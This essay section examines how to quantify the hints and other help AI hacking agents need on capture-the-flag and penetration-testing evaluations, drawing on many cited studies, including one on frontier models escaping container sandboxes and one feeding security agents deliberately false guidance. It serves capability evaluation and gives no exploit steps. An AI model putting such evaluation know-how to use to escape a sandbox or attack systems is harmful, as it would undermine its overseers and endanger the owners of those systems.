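Equal amounts of information also don't guarantee equal success. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests models on a guessing game with yes/no questions. Ten questions are just enough to find one of 1,024 candidates if each question halves the number remaining. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both opened with questions that split the candidates almost evenly, each giving about one bit of information, but Kimi won 82% of its games and Sol won 72%.

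### The rise in the solve rate

An evaluator can measure a hint's effect on the solve rate instead of analysing the hint itself. The log gain is log₂(p₁/p₀), where p₀ is the solve rate without the hint and p₁ is the rate with it. A rise from 2% to 32% is a 16-fold increase, or a log gain of four bits. If a second hint then doubles the rate to 64%, the combined log gain is five bits.

Log gain equals search-space bits only in a special case. Suppose an agent tries the 64 hosts in random order and always succeeds once it reaches the right one. The value of naming that host then depends on how many hosts the agent has time to try:

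| Hosts the agent can try | Solve rate without the hint | Log gain | Search-space bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 25% | 2 | 6 |
| 64 | 100% | 0 | 6 |

Log gain has a serious problem when the agent has never solved the task unaided. If the true unaided solve rate is zero, the formula divides by zero. If the agent has merely failed every run so far, we know only that the gain exceeds some minimum. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time with the hint. After 30 straight unaided failures, the unaided rate could still be 9.5%, so the gain is at least 2.4 bits. After 300 failures, the unaided rate is at most 1%, and the minimum rises to 5.6 bits. The agent and the hint are the same in both cases, so the minimum mostly reflects how many unaided runs the evaluator tried.

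The estimate is also very noisy when the success rate is just above the floor. If the 2% in the first example came from one success in 50 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to about 11%. The log gain could then be anything from 1.6 to 9.3 bits, even if we knew the 32% exactly.

The largest test of hints on hacking tasks among the studies here comes from an effort to train better agents. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, assembled 658 CTF challenges and collected write-ups, in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge. After removing the flags, they gave the write-ups to six models as hints. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217, a log gain of 0.37 bits. The table gives the solve rates for each model, with the gains worked out from them:

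| Model | Without write-ups | With write-ups | Gain in points | Log gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 8.2 | 0.71 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most in percentage points, but Qwen3-14B gained about twice as many bits because it started from a much lower success rate. Whether write-ups help strong or weak models more therefore depends on which unit is used.

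All these figures understate how much a write-up helps, because the researchers found write-ups for only 150 of the 658 challenges. If the other results stayed the same, the 49 extra successes all came from those 150, a rise of about 33 percentage points. The unaided solve rate on those challenges was then at most 67%, so the log gain was at least 0.57 bits and perhaps much more. Averaging over challenges also hides those that probably went from no successes to at least one, for which the log gain has no definite value.

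### The computing a hint saves

A hint may also let an agent succeed sooner. Compute saved is the number of tokens the agent needs to reach a given solve rate without the hint, divided by the number it needs with the hint. If the agent needs 50 million tokens per attempt to reach a 30% solve rate alone and 5 million with the hint, the hint saves a factor of ten. In the example with 64 hosts, naming the right one saves a factor of 32 at a 50% solve rate and 64 at 100%.

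Extra tokens can replace some hints. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. If an evaluator had stopped at 10 million and the agent had then succeeded with a hint, the evaluator would have concluded that the agent needed the hint, even though five times the tokens would have been enough. A statement such as "needs one hint" is therefore incomplete without the token budget.

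But tokens can't replace a fact that the agent can't find or guess, such as a long random password. The 8% figure doesn't show how common such obstacles are, because AISI doesn't divide the remaining tasks into those solved within 10 million tokens and those still unsolved at 50 million. The exchange rate between tokens and hints also differs between models. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, which tended to level off. If an agent levels off below the target solve rate, no number of tokens can match a hint that raises it to that rate.

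Replacing a hint with more tokens can be expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the solve rate. In its illustrative example, a model rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a hint that adds 16 points is worth about three doublings, or eight times the tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so matching the hint would cost about $80 per run if costs rose in proportion. The conversion fails once the curve flattens, as it must before the solve rate reaches 100%.

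An evaluator could avoid choosing a target solve rate by using Irregular's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that have little chance of succeeding. The evaluator could compare the lowest cost per success with and without the hint.

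### Why the same hint helps one agent more than another

In standard information theory, the information in a message doesn't depend on how hard the message is to interpret. An encrypted copy of an opponent's plans contains as much information about them as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits.

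Usable information depends on the prediction methods available to the reader. Each method has a score, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the method gives to the correct answer. Usable information is the lowest score the reader can achieve without the message, minus the lowest score with it. The encrypted plans contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the encryption. Decrypting them creates usable information, although it adds no information by the standard definition.

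OpenAI's memory addresses fit this theory well. GPT-5.3-Codex apparently worked out what it needed from the program itself, so an attacker with a copy of the program and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the addresses. By the standard definition, they provide zero bits of information to anyone who has the program. But the earlier models, which couldn't do the same analysis, failed without the addresses and succeeded with them.

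*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) adapted the theory to single examples. Its measure is log₂ of the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the input, minus log₂ of the probability without it. A hint that raises one model's probability from 1/64 to 1/2 is worth five bits to that model, but only one bit to a model that starts at 1/4 and also ends at 1/2. Log gain is the same calculation, using the probability of solving the task instead of the probability of a correct answer.

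The value for a single example is negative when the input makes the correct answer seem less likely. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, models mostly agreed on which examples were easy when judging whether one sentence follows from another, with correlations above 0.80, but they agreed less on a grammar test, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.65. How well a hint's value carries over from one model to another may also depend on the type of task.

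Small tests can exaggerate differences in how much hints affect each model. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), removing the hints from 40 puzzles lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0, a difference of about two puzzles. That difference could easily be due to chance, because when the researchers reran 215 other puzzles with nothing changed, between 9 and 13 results flipped in each direction.

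### Letting the agent set the price

To measure help in search-space bits, someone must decide how likely each candidate is. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, leave this to the model that receives the help. That model asks a multiple-choice question and assigns each answer a probability. A second model, which knows the solution, then picks an answer, which counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the first model gave it. If an agent asks which of 64 hosts is vulnerable, the right answer counts as two bits if the agent had given it a probability of 1/4, and six if it had considered all the hosts equally likely.

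The researchers prove that if a model succeeds with K bits of guidance, it has at least a 2^−K chance of succeeding alone. Here "alone" means that the model answers the same questions itself, picking answers at random according to its own probabilities. It then has a 2^−K chance of picking the guide's answers, and it may also succeed with different ones. Unlike expert bits, this measure doesn't count routine steps, because a step on which the model asks no question adds no bits.

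It also gives a definite figure for facts that an agent could never realistically guess. Suppose an agent lacks a password of eight random lowercase letters and asks for one letter at a time. Each letter counts as log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of help, so the whole password counts as 37.6. An agent that lacks ten such passwords would need 376 bits, although both agents have a solve rate of practically zero without help.

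Wen and colleagues tested the method on research ideas rather than hacking, asking five models to reconstruct the main ideas of 87 recent AI papers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed the least guidance to recover the core idea, a median of 69.9 bits. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits, compared with 1,147 bits to reproduce a summary of the idea word for word. The amount of guidance barely correlated with the length of the paper or the summary, which is more evidence against measuring help by its length.

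Replacing the guide model in a test of Claude Opus 5 barely changed the median help needed, from 45.0 to 44.9 bits, probably because a guide can only choose among answers that the other model has written. However, the amount for individual papers varied considerably between repeated runs, so measuring the help needed for one task requires several runs.

The number of bits needed also depends on how well a model asks questions and judges probabilities, which may have little to do with its ability to carry out an attack. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased the median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits, although the model recovered all 40 ideas in that test instead of 39. If the same happened on hacking tasks, an agent that reasoned more and solved more of them would appear to need more help.

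## How much does the wording of a hint change the result?

Two evaluators who give an agent the same facts in different words should measure about the same need for help. Testing whether they do requires changing only the wording of a hint, which is difficult because a rewritten hint often also differs in specificity, timing, or relevance.

### Four ways to change one hint

Agent A in the invented range finds the service but overlooks the credential in the service's settings file. An evaluator could start with the hint "The credential is in the service's settings file" and change it in four ways:

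| What changes | Altered hint |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Check the service's settings file, which contains the credential." |
| Specificity | "The credential is in one of the service's files." |
| Order or timing | The original sentence, but only after the agent has searched elsewhere for an hour |
| Relevance | "Some passwords on this network have expired." |

An agent may do worse with the less specific hint because it has more files to search. An agent that gets a hint late has less budget left and a long record of failed attempts to read through. The hint about expired passwords could do harm even if it is true, because the agent might find the right password and assume it no longer works.

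Most experiments with hints on hacking tasks vary how specific the hints are. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues insert each level's hints into the same prompt template, so the differences between levels come from what the agent is told and don't show the effect of wording the same hint differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) doesn't isolate wording either, because it rewrote vague instructions to make the success criteria explicit, which gave agents more information. Agents then succeeded more consistently over repeated runs. The paper also tested feedback during a run, but that doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the feedback depended on what the agent had got wrong.

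A test that seems unaided can still contain specific hints. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) notes that the standard instructions for one target in Auto-Pen-Bench, a penetration-testing benchmark, included a username and password, the location of the flag and the tool to use. The researchers removed such details before testing their own agents. An evaluator who used the original instructions as the unaided condition would underestimate how much help the agents needed.

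### What happens when only the wording changes?

No published experiment on hacking agents seems to have reworded a hint while keeping its content fixed. The closest is *Honeyval* (2026), a study of honeypots (decoy systems for attracting and studying attackers), which tested hacking agents on real vulnerable applications with three different prompts. Success rates varied between prompts, but not drastically and with no consistent trend across agents. However, the prompts also differed in their goals. In one, the agent only had to exploit the application, while in another it also had to watch for honeypots. The agents also succeeded often, and wording might have more effect on an agent that barely succeeds.

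The best evidence comes from tasks other than cyberattacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a casual user, with typos and abbreviations. The robustness score is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so a model that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially. The latest models generally did somewhat better.

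This score suits a large benchmark better than a test of hints on one hard task. Suppose a rewording raises the solve rate from 20% to 80% on half the tasks and lowers it from 80% to 20% on the other half. The average is 50% both times, so the model gets a perfect score of 1, even though the solve rate on every task changed by 60 percentage points. The score is also capped at 1, so bad luck on the paraphrases can lower it but good luck can't raise it above 1. A model unaffected by wording will therefore tend to score slightly below 1.

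Rewording can also easily change the content, as one of the published paraphrases shows. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A casual version mentions France and asks about Paris, which saves the agent two steps of reasoning. A hint reworded this way would give more help than the original.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) found an extreme effect in a much smaller experiment, where agents worked in simulated public-service settings with open-ended prompts. In 60% of runs with the original prompt, a Qwen model in an education scenario wrote that it needed an instruction. The rate was 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. There were only ten runs per wording, but if the true rate had been 50% for both rewordings, the chance of such a complete split would have been about 1 in 500,000. So wording can have a very large effect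 on what an agent does. The effect on solve rates could be much smaller, because solving a hacking task takes a series of correct actions, whereas a small change in tone could easily make an agent ask for instructions.

The effect of wording could also be larger for agents than for models answering single questions. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on rewording uses single questions, while an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into its later actions. But an agent that opens the wrong file can also see that the credential isn't there and reread the hint. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the task lets the agent notice and undo its mistakes.

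### Are better models less sensitive?

Using a larger model doesn't seem to guarantee stable responses when a problem is restated. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) tested seven models on reasoning problems in several equivalent forms, including paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and versions with the facts in a different order. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was one of the smaller ones, and its response stayed unchanged in only 79.6% of cases.

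Newer models may depend less on how people set them up. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares coding agents on 500 tasks. Changing the software around the model, including its prompts, changed the solve rate by 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The software also determines which tools the model has, so these figures don't measure wording alone. But the researchers also looked at the agents' behaviour and concluded that prompts steer stronger models less.

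If this holds for hints, a comparison between an old and a new model could depend on whether the evaluator happened to choose a wording that suited the old one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences in how much the same hint helps each model, and the effect of wording would add to these.

### Ten runs per wording are too few

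Suppose an agent has a true solve rate of 50% with a hint, however the evaluator words it. With ten runs per wording, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. The measured rates for two wordings will differ by at least 40 points about 12% of the time, so results of 30% and 70% are weak evidence that the wording matters. If the evaluator tests six equally good wordings, the best will score about 70% on average and the worst about 30%.

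This is a problem whenever researchers try several prompts and publish the best result. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, prepared six prompts for Claude Code that differed in small ways, such as a warning about decoy flags, and reported the results of the best one. That is reasonable for estimating what an agent can do with some tuning, but the best score probably includes some luck. Without the other five scores, readers can't tell how much the wording mattered.

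An agent's behavior can vary between runs even when the prompt stays fixed. In a larger experiment, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, so an evaluator who changed the wording between two runs would almost certainly see the strategy change and might wrongly credit the wording. Even with 100 runs, a solve rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either way. According to Erdem, earlier studies typically report only one to ten runs per model.

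An evaluator needs a little over 20 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true solve rates of 30% and 70%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes nearly 400 runs with each wording. It is therefore practical to detect large effects of wording on most hacking tasks, but usually not small ones.

### Hints that mislead

An irrelevant hint can lower an agent's performance more than a badly worded one. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave agents 104 questions to answer from messy databases. The hints described problems with each dataset as a whole, such as identifiers in inconsistent formats, so some were irrelevant to a given question. Without the hints, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate rose by two percentage points and GPT-5.5's by one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by four.

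These changes are small enough to be chance, but an agent's record on one question shows how a hint misled it. The agent found the right answer, then read a hint about corrupted identifiers that applied only to other questions. It assumed it had made a mistake and submitted a wrong answer. Without the hints, it was right in two of five runs, though five runs are too few to prove much.

On another dataset, the agents needed the hint to notice that identifiers were corrupted and check them row by row. Without it, they did less checking and gave the wrong answer. So hints can be essential for some questions and harmful for others even when the average change is near zero.

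Something similar happens to hacking agents that consult a knowledge base, a searchable collection of general hacking advice. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes tests of six such systems with and without their knowledge bases. Three did significantly better without them, with one score rising from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. The researchers found that the retrieved advice often didn't match the target and led the agents to pursue the wrong attack. A hint adapted from the solution to a similar-looking task could easily mislead an agent in the same way.

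False hints can be worse still. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested security agents with deliberately false guidance. Some agents dismissed a real vulnerability, some pursued one that didn't exist, and others identified the right type of vulnerability but followed a flawed plan for exploiting it. A hint writer's honest mistake could have any of these effects.

Most measures of help would not show that a hint is misleading. A misleading hint still adds one to the hint count and several tokens to the total length. Log gain would be negative if the hint lowered the solve rate, but on a task the agent never solves unaided, the rate is already zero. The hint would look useless rather than harmful, and the evaluator might then add a second hint that only corrects the first. A better check is to start with the full set of hints, which gives a solve rate above zero, and remove one at a time. If the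 solve rate rises when a hint is removed, that hint was probably harmful.

### When the test setup is the problem

An agent can also seem to need hints because the evaluator set up the test badly. For example, in 2024 an agent called EnIGMA, with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of the 100 high-school-level CTF tasks in the InterCode-CTF benchmark. Later that year, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with a simple agent that reasoned before each command, made a plan partway through, and had up to five attempts at each task.

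The gap between 72% and 95% exaggerates the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which relied on internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the other 85 tasks, it solved 85% of them. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks seemed simple.

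Comparisons within the study avoid the first of these problems. With the original simple agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten. The team also found that agents often got the flag but reached the ten-turn limit before they could submit it, so they needed another turn rather than a hint.

Technical failures can have the same effect. In Erdem's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 of 100 runs, and overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short the other 39. Before rewriting a hint that doesn't seem to work, an evaluator should check that the agent had enough turns, working tools and an uninterrupted run.

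### Would another expert give the same hint?

People differ greatly in how well they direct an AI. Tang and colleagues studied 41 participants who could consult an AI assistant during a live 24-hour CTF competition. Of the tasks they worked on with the assistant and whose outcome was known, participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62%, compared with 27% for those with less. Wording alone doesn't explain this gap. The most successful players also told the assistant what they had noticed, for example that a server seemed to delay its replies on purpose. The most common approach overall was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. The groups may also have worked on different challenges.

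In the same study, one agent's developers returned to five challenges that it had failed alone, and solved two of them by stepping in briefly. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its machine didn't have. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to examine more of the code. Another expert might have started by giving the agent a machine with a display, and the agent might then have needed a different number of interventions and different skills to finish.

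There seems to be no published figure for how often experts agree on which hint to give a stuck agent, or on which of its proposed actions to pick. The closest is from Marchand and colleagues, who had three experts rate the difficulty of 18 tasks. The experts' agreement was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good agreement, but experts can agree that a task takes an hour and still disagree about what to do first.

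Some evaluations don't address this question because they rely on a single expert. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, had a language model grade agents' work on 50 CTF challenges by comparing it with one expert's write-up of each solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64% of the challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48%, but Pro got the higher grade for its approach. The researchers attribute this to Flash being less systematic, but Flash may instead have taken valid routes that the write-ups didn't mention. A second write-up for each challenge would help distinguish these explanations.

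Experts' disagreement over the agent's next action would be fairly easy to measure. An evaluator could save the lists of proposals from an expert best-of-N run, show them to several experts separately, and compare their picks without running the agent again. This would show the spread in expert bits at each step, but not for a whole run, because different picks lead to different situations later.

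### Separating wording from everything else

A proper test of wording would use a crossed design, in which several people each write several versions of the same hints and an evaluator tries every version with every model on every task. For example, four people could each write three versions of the hints for ten tasks, and the evaluator could run three models ten times on each task with each version. That makes 3,600 runs, which would cost about $36,000 at the $10 per run that AISI reported for its 50-million-token limit.

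The hint writers would all start from the same list of facts. Someone who hasn't seen the results would then check that each version contains exactly those facts, which would catch additions like the mention of Paris. Each version would reach the agent at the same point in its run. The evaluator could vary specificity, timing and relevance one at a time in separate tests.

*Skill Roulette* (2026) studies when coding agents use optional sets of instructions called skills. The researchers tested changes to the prompt on items where the agent used the skill about half the time, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. They also reran the original prompt for comparison, which matters because an item may have scored near 50% the first time partly by luck. Both methods are worth copying for hints. The evaluator would choose tasks that the agent solves about half the time with the original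 hint, then run that hint again alongside the reworded versions.

The next step is to work out how much of the variation in solve rates comes from each source:

| Source of variation | What it means if it is large |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with the same wording | The evaluator needs more runs |
| Different wordings by one author | One version of a hint isn't enough |
| Different authors | One hint writer isn't enough |
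| Wordings that suit some models better than others | The ranking of agents may depend on the wording |
| Wordings that suit some tasks better than others | Results for single tasks are unreliable, even if the average is stable |

This calculation requires repeated runs of each wording. Suppose ten runs per wording give solve rates that average near 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across wordings of the same hint. Chance alone would produce about 16 points. Variances add, so the real spread between wordings is about √(20² − 16²), or 12 points. An evaluator who didn't subtract the noise would greatly overstate the effect of wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise treats consistency between identical runs and robustness to rewording as separate properties, and notes that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions but fail when the instructions change.

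If wording has an effect of this size, it is better to spread runs over many wordings than to repeat one. The solve rate from 120 runs of a single wording would typically differ from the average over all possible wordings by about 13 points, almost entirely because of the choice of wording. Splitting the 120 runs evenly among 12 wordings would reduce the typical error to about 6 points.

For ranking agents, the most important row in the table covers wordings that suit some models better than others. If a clearer hint raises every agent's solve rate by ten points, the agents will seem to need less help but their order won't change. A hint that helps agent A and confuses agent B could change the order, so the ranking may depend on who wrote the hint. An evaluator can rank the agents separately for each of the 12 versions and publish how often the order changes.

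## Does the help needed fall smoothly as agents improve?

Even if the wording of hints made no difference, the help an agent needs might not fall gradually as the agent improves. The measure is smooth only if small improvements in the agent produce small changes in the help it needs. If a task has 20 hints and every agent needs either all of them or none, for example, counting hints gives no more information than recording a pass or a fail.

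### Five equally hard steps

Suppose a task has five steps. An agent gets one try at each and passes it with probability p, independently of the others, so its unaided solve rate is p^5. If each hint guarantees that the agent passes one step, the solve rate with h hints is p^(5−h). The table compares four measures as p increases.

| Measure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
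| Unaided solve rate | 3.1% | 16.8% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| The same rate in bits (−log₂) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Hints needed for at least 50% success | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average number of hints, if given only after a failed step | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The hint count in the third row falls unevenly. An agent with p = 0.7 solves the task five times as often as one with p = 0.5, but both need four hints, because three hints raise the better agent's solve rate only to 0.7², or 49%. Between p = 0.70 and p = 0.88, the count falls from four to zero. Any agent below p = 0.5 needs all five hints, so the count is the same for p = 0.49 and p = 0.01, although their unaided solve rates correspond to 5 bits and 33 bits.

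Rounding explains some of this. If we interpolate between the solve rates at neighbouring hint counts, the four agents need about 4, 3, 1.9 and 0 hints. The target success rate matters more. With a target of 10%, the agents need 2, 0, 0 and 0 hints, and with a target of 90% they need 5, 5, 5 and 4. A single target therefore separates only agents whose solve rates are near it.

In the last row, which needs no target, the evaluator gives a hint only when the agent fails a step. The average number of hints is then 5(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The agents and the hints are the same as in the third row, so the unevenness in the third row comes from how the hints are counted.

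Real steps are rarely independent. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose checking this by comparing the product of an agent's milestone success rates with its actual solve rate. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product is 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, something about the full run has lowered its success rate by a factor of about four, or two bits. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs, on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each fix started from correct code but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. On tasks like these, a hint that completes one step cleanly also makes later steps easier, so it helps more than the five-step model implies. The check works poorly for agents that almost never succeed, because the uncertainty in the comparison grows rapidly as any of the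 success rates approaches zero.

### One nearly impossible step

Now suppose that one of the five steps succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, whatever the agent's p on the other four. The unaided solve rate is then 1 in 16,000 (14.0 bits) at p = 0.5 and about 1 in 1,500 (10.6 bits) at p = 0.9. The agents still differ in theory, but even the best has a 98% chance of failing 30 runs in a row.

If the evaluator gives hints in the order of the steps, the number needed for 50% success depends on where the hard step comes:

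| Position of the hard step | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Last | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the hard step comes last, all four agents look equally weak. If the best agent learns to pass that step 90% of the time, its hint count drops from five to zero, although it could already do the steps covered by four of those hints. If the evaluator could skip straight to the useful hint, the count would drop from one to zero, which describes the change in the agent much better.

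Even then, the hint count doesn't show progress on the hard step. An agent that does the other four steps perfectly needs one hint whether its chance of passing the hard step is one in a million or 49%. Measured in bits, the help it needs falls from about 20 to about 1 between those two chances. Hint counts are therefore better at showing how many obstacles remain than how close the agent is to passing each one.

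Bottlenecks like this seem common in hacking tasks. On Online Retailer, several agents could follow the plan only as far as step 4. The map in AgentCyberRange barely helped because it didn't address what was stopping the agents.

Experts can try to locate the bottleneck before any agent attempts the task. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which experts score the difficulty of each step, usually from 0 to 10. The combined score is ln(Σe^s − (n − 1)), where s is a step's score and n is the number of steps, plus up to two points for planning the whole operation. One step scored 8 and nine scored 3 combine to 8.06 before the planning points, so the nine easier steps add almost nothing. But the scores measure difficulty for humans. An agent may get stuck at a different step, which an evaluator can find by giving it one hint at a time.

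### Are sudden drops an artefact of scoring?

A similar problem led to a dispute about language models in general. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability about p^L. This is the five-step model's formula for the unaided solve rate, and it becomes steeper as L grows. With 100 tokens or steps, raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), changes much more gradually, as does the average number of hints after failed steps.

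Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems by scoring the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, while the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities.

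The lowest sufficient level of help is also an all-or-nothing score, since an agent either reaches the target at a given level or doesn't. A sudden drop in this score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability. Publishing the solve rate at every level would also help show whether the gain was gradual, provided there are enough runs to tell a 1% solve rate from zero.

But a smooth score can measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose correct answer is 9724. The answer is one token from correct but off by 7,000. Similarly, an exploit with one wrong memory address may be only a few tokens from a working one, but the attacker gains nothing from it.

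Some jumps also remain when researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models improved abruptly on two multiple-choice benchmarks once their training loss (average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, even when scored by the probability they gave the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small models, varying only the random starting point. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the copies split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, even under a continuous score. The share of copies with the ability rose gradually with size. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

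An agent's need for help could therefore drop suddenly because of a real improvement, such as learning the technique that the hard step requires. Luck in training could also account for part of a drop between two releases, because a developer usually releases only one copy of each model.

Averages can hide real jumps as well. Suppose an agent's need for help on each of 50 tasks falls from five hints to none in a single release, but the release differs from task to task. The average will then fall gradually. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of several thousand models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, but smooth averages don't rule out sudden changes on single tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims a jump, including a continuous score, separate results for tasks of different difficulty, and varied prompts.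 The same checks would suit a claim that an agent suddenly needs less help.

### Putting levels of help on one scale

Item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT, offers a way to estimate the distances between levels of help. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. With help included, the simplest model is:

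log-odds of success = agent's ability − task's difficulty + effect of the level of help

The effect is zero for unaided runs. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 4, a plan has an effect of 2, and partial code has an effect of 5:

| Agent | Unaided | With plan | With partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (ability 0) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Stronger (ability 1.5) | 7.6% | 37.8% | 92.4% |

The plan adds 10 percentage points for the weaker agent and 30 for the stronger one, although it counts as the same amount of help for both in the model. Its effect is larger than the gap in ability between the agents, so the weaker agent does better with the plan than the stronger agent does without it. In the model, the step from no help to the plan has a size of 2, and the step from the plan to the code has a size of 3.

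An evaluator would estimate all the abilities, difficulties and effects together from many agents' results on many tasks. The estimated effect of a plan would come mainly from tasks that agents sometimes solve both with and without one. The evaluator could then use that estimate on a task that an agent has never solved unaided. If the agent succeeds 12% of the time with the plan, the model predicts that it would succeed 1.8% of the time without it. These predictions could show differences between agents that all score zero unaided, but they rely entirely on the plan having its usual effect on that task.

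*CWE-bench* (2026) includes a version of this model without a term for help, fitted to results from 250 defensive security tasks that each agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. The model predicts that even the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, with an uncertainty interval of 48 to 78 tasks. Every agent failed all four attempts at some of the tasks. From those results alone, the estimated difficulty of such a task would be infinite, so the estimate depends on the model's other assumptions. Successes with help would give evaluators data on how hard these tasks are.

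### Does a level help every agent equally?

Under the model, a level of help adds the same amount to every agent's log-odds. This doesn't hold in the five-step task, where a hint for one step raises the log-odds by 0.73 for an agent with p = 0.5 but only 0.28 for one with p = 0.9, because the better agent would probably have passed that step anyway. The difference can be much larger when there is a bottleneck, since a plan does little for an agent that already knows the route but can't write the exploit.

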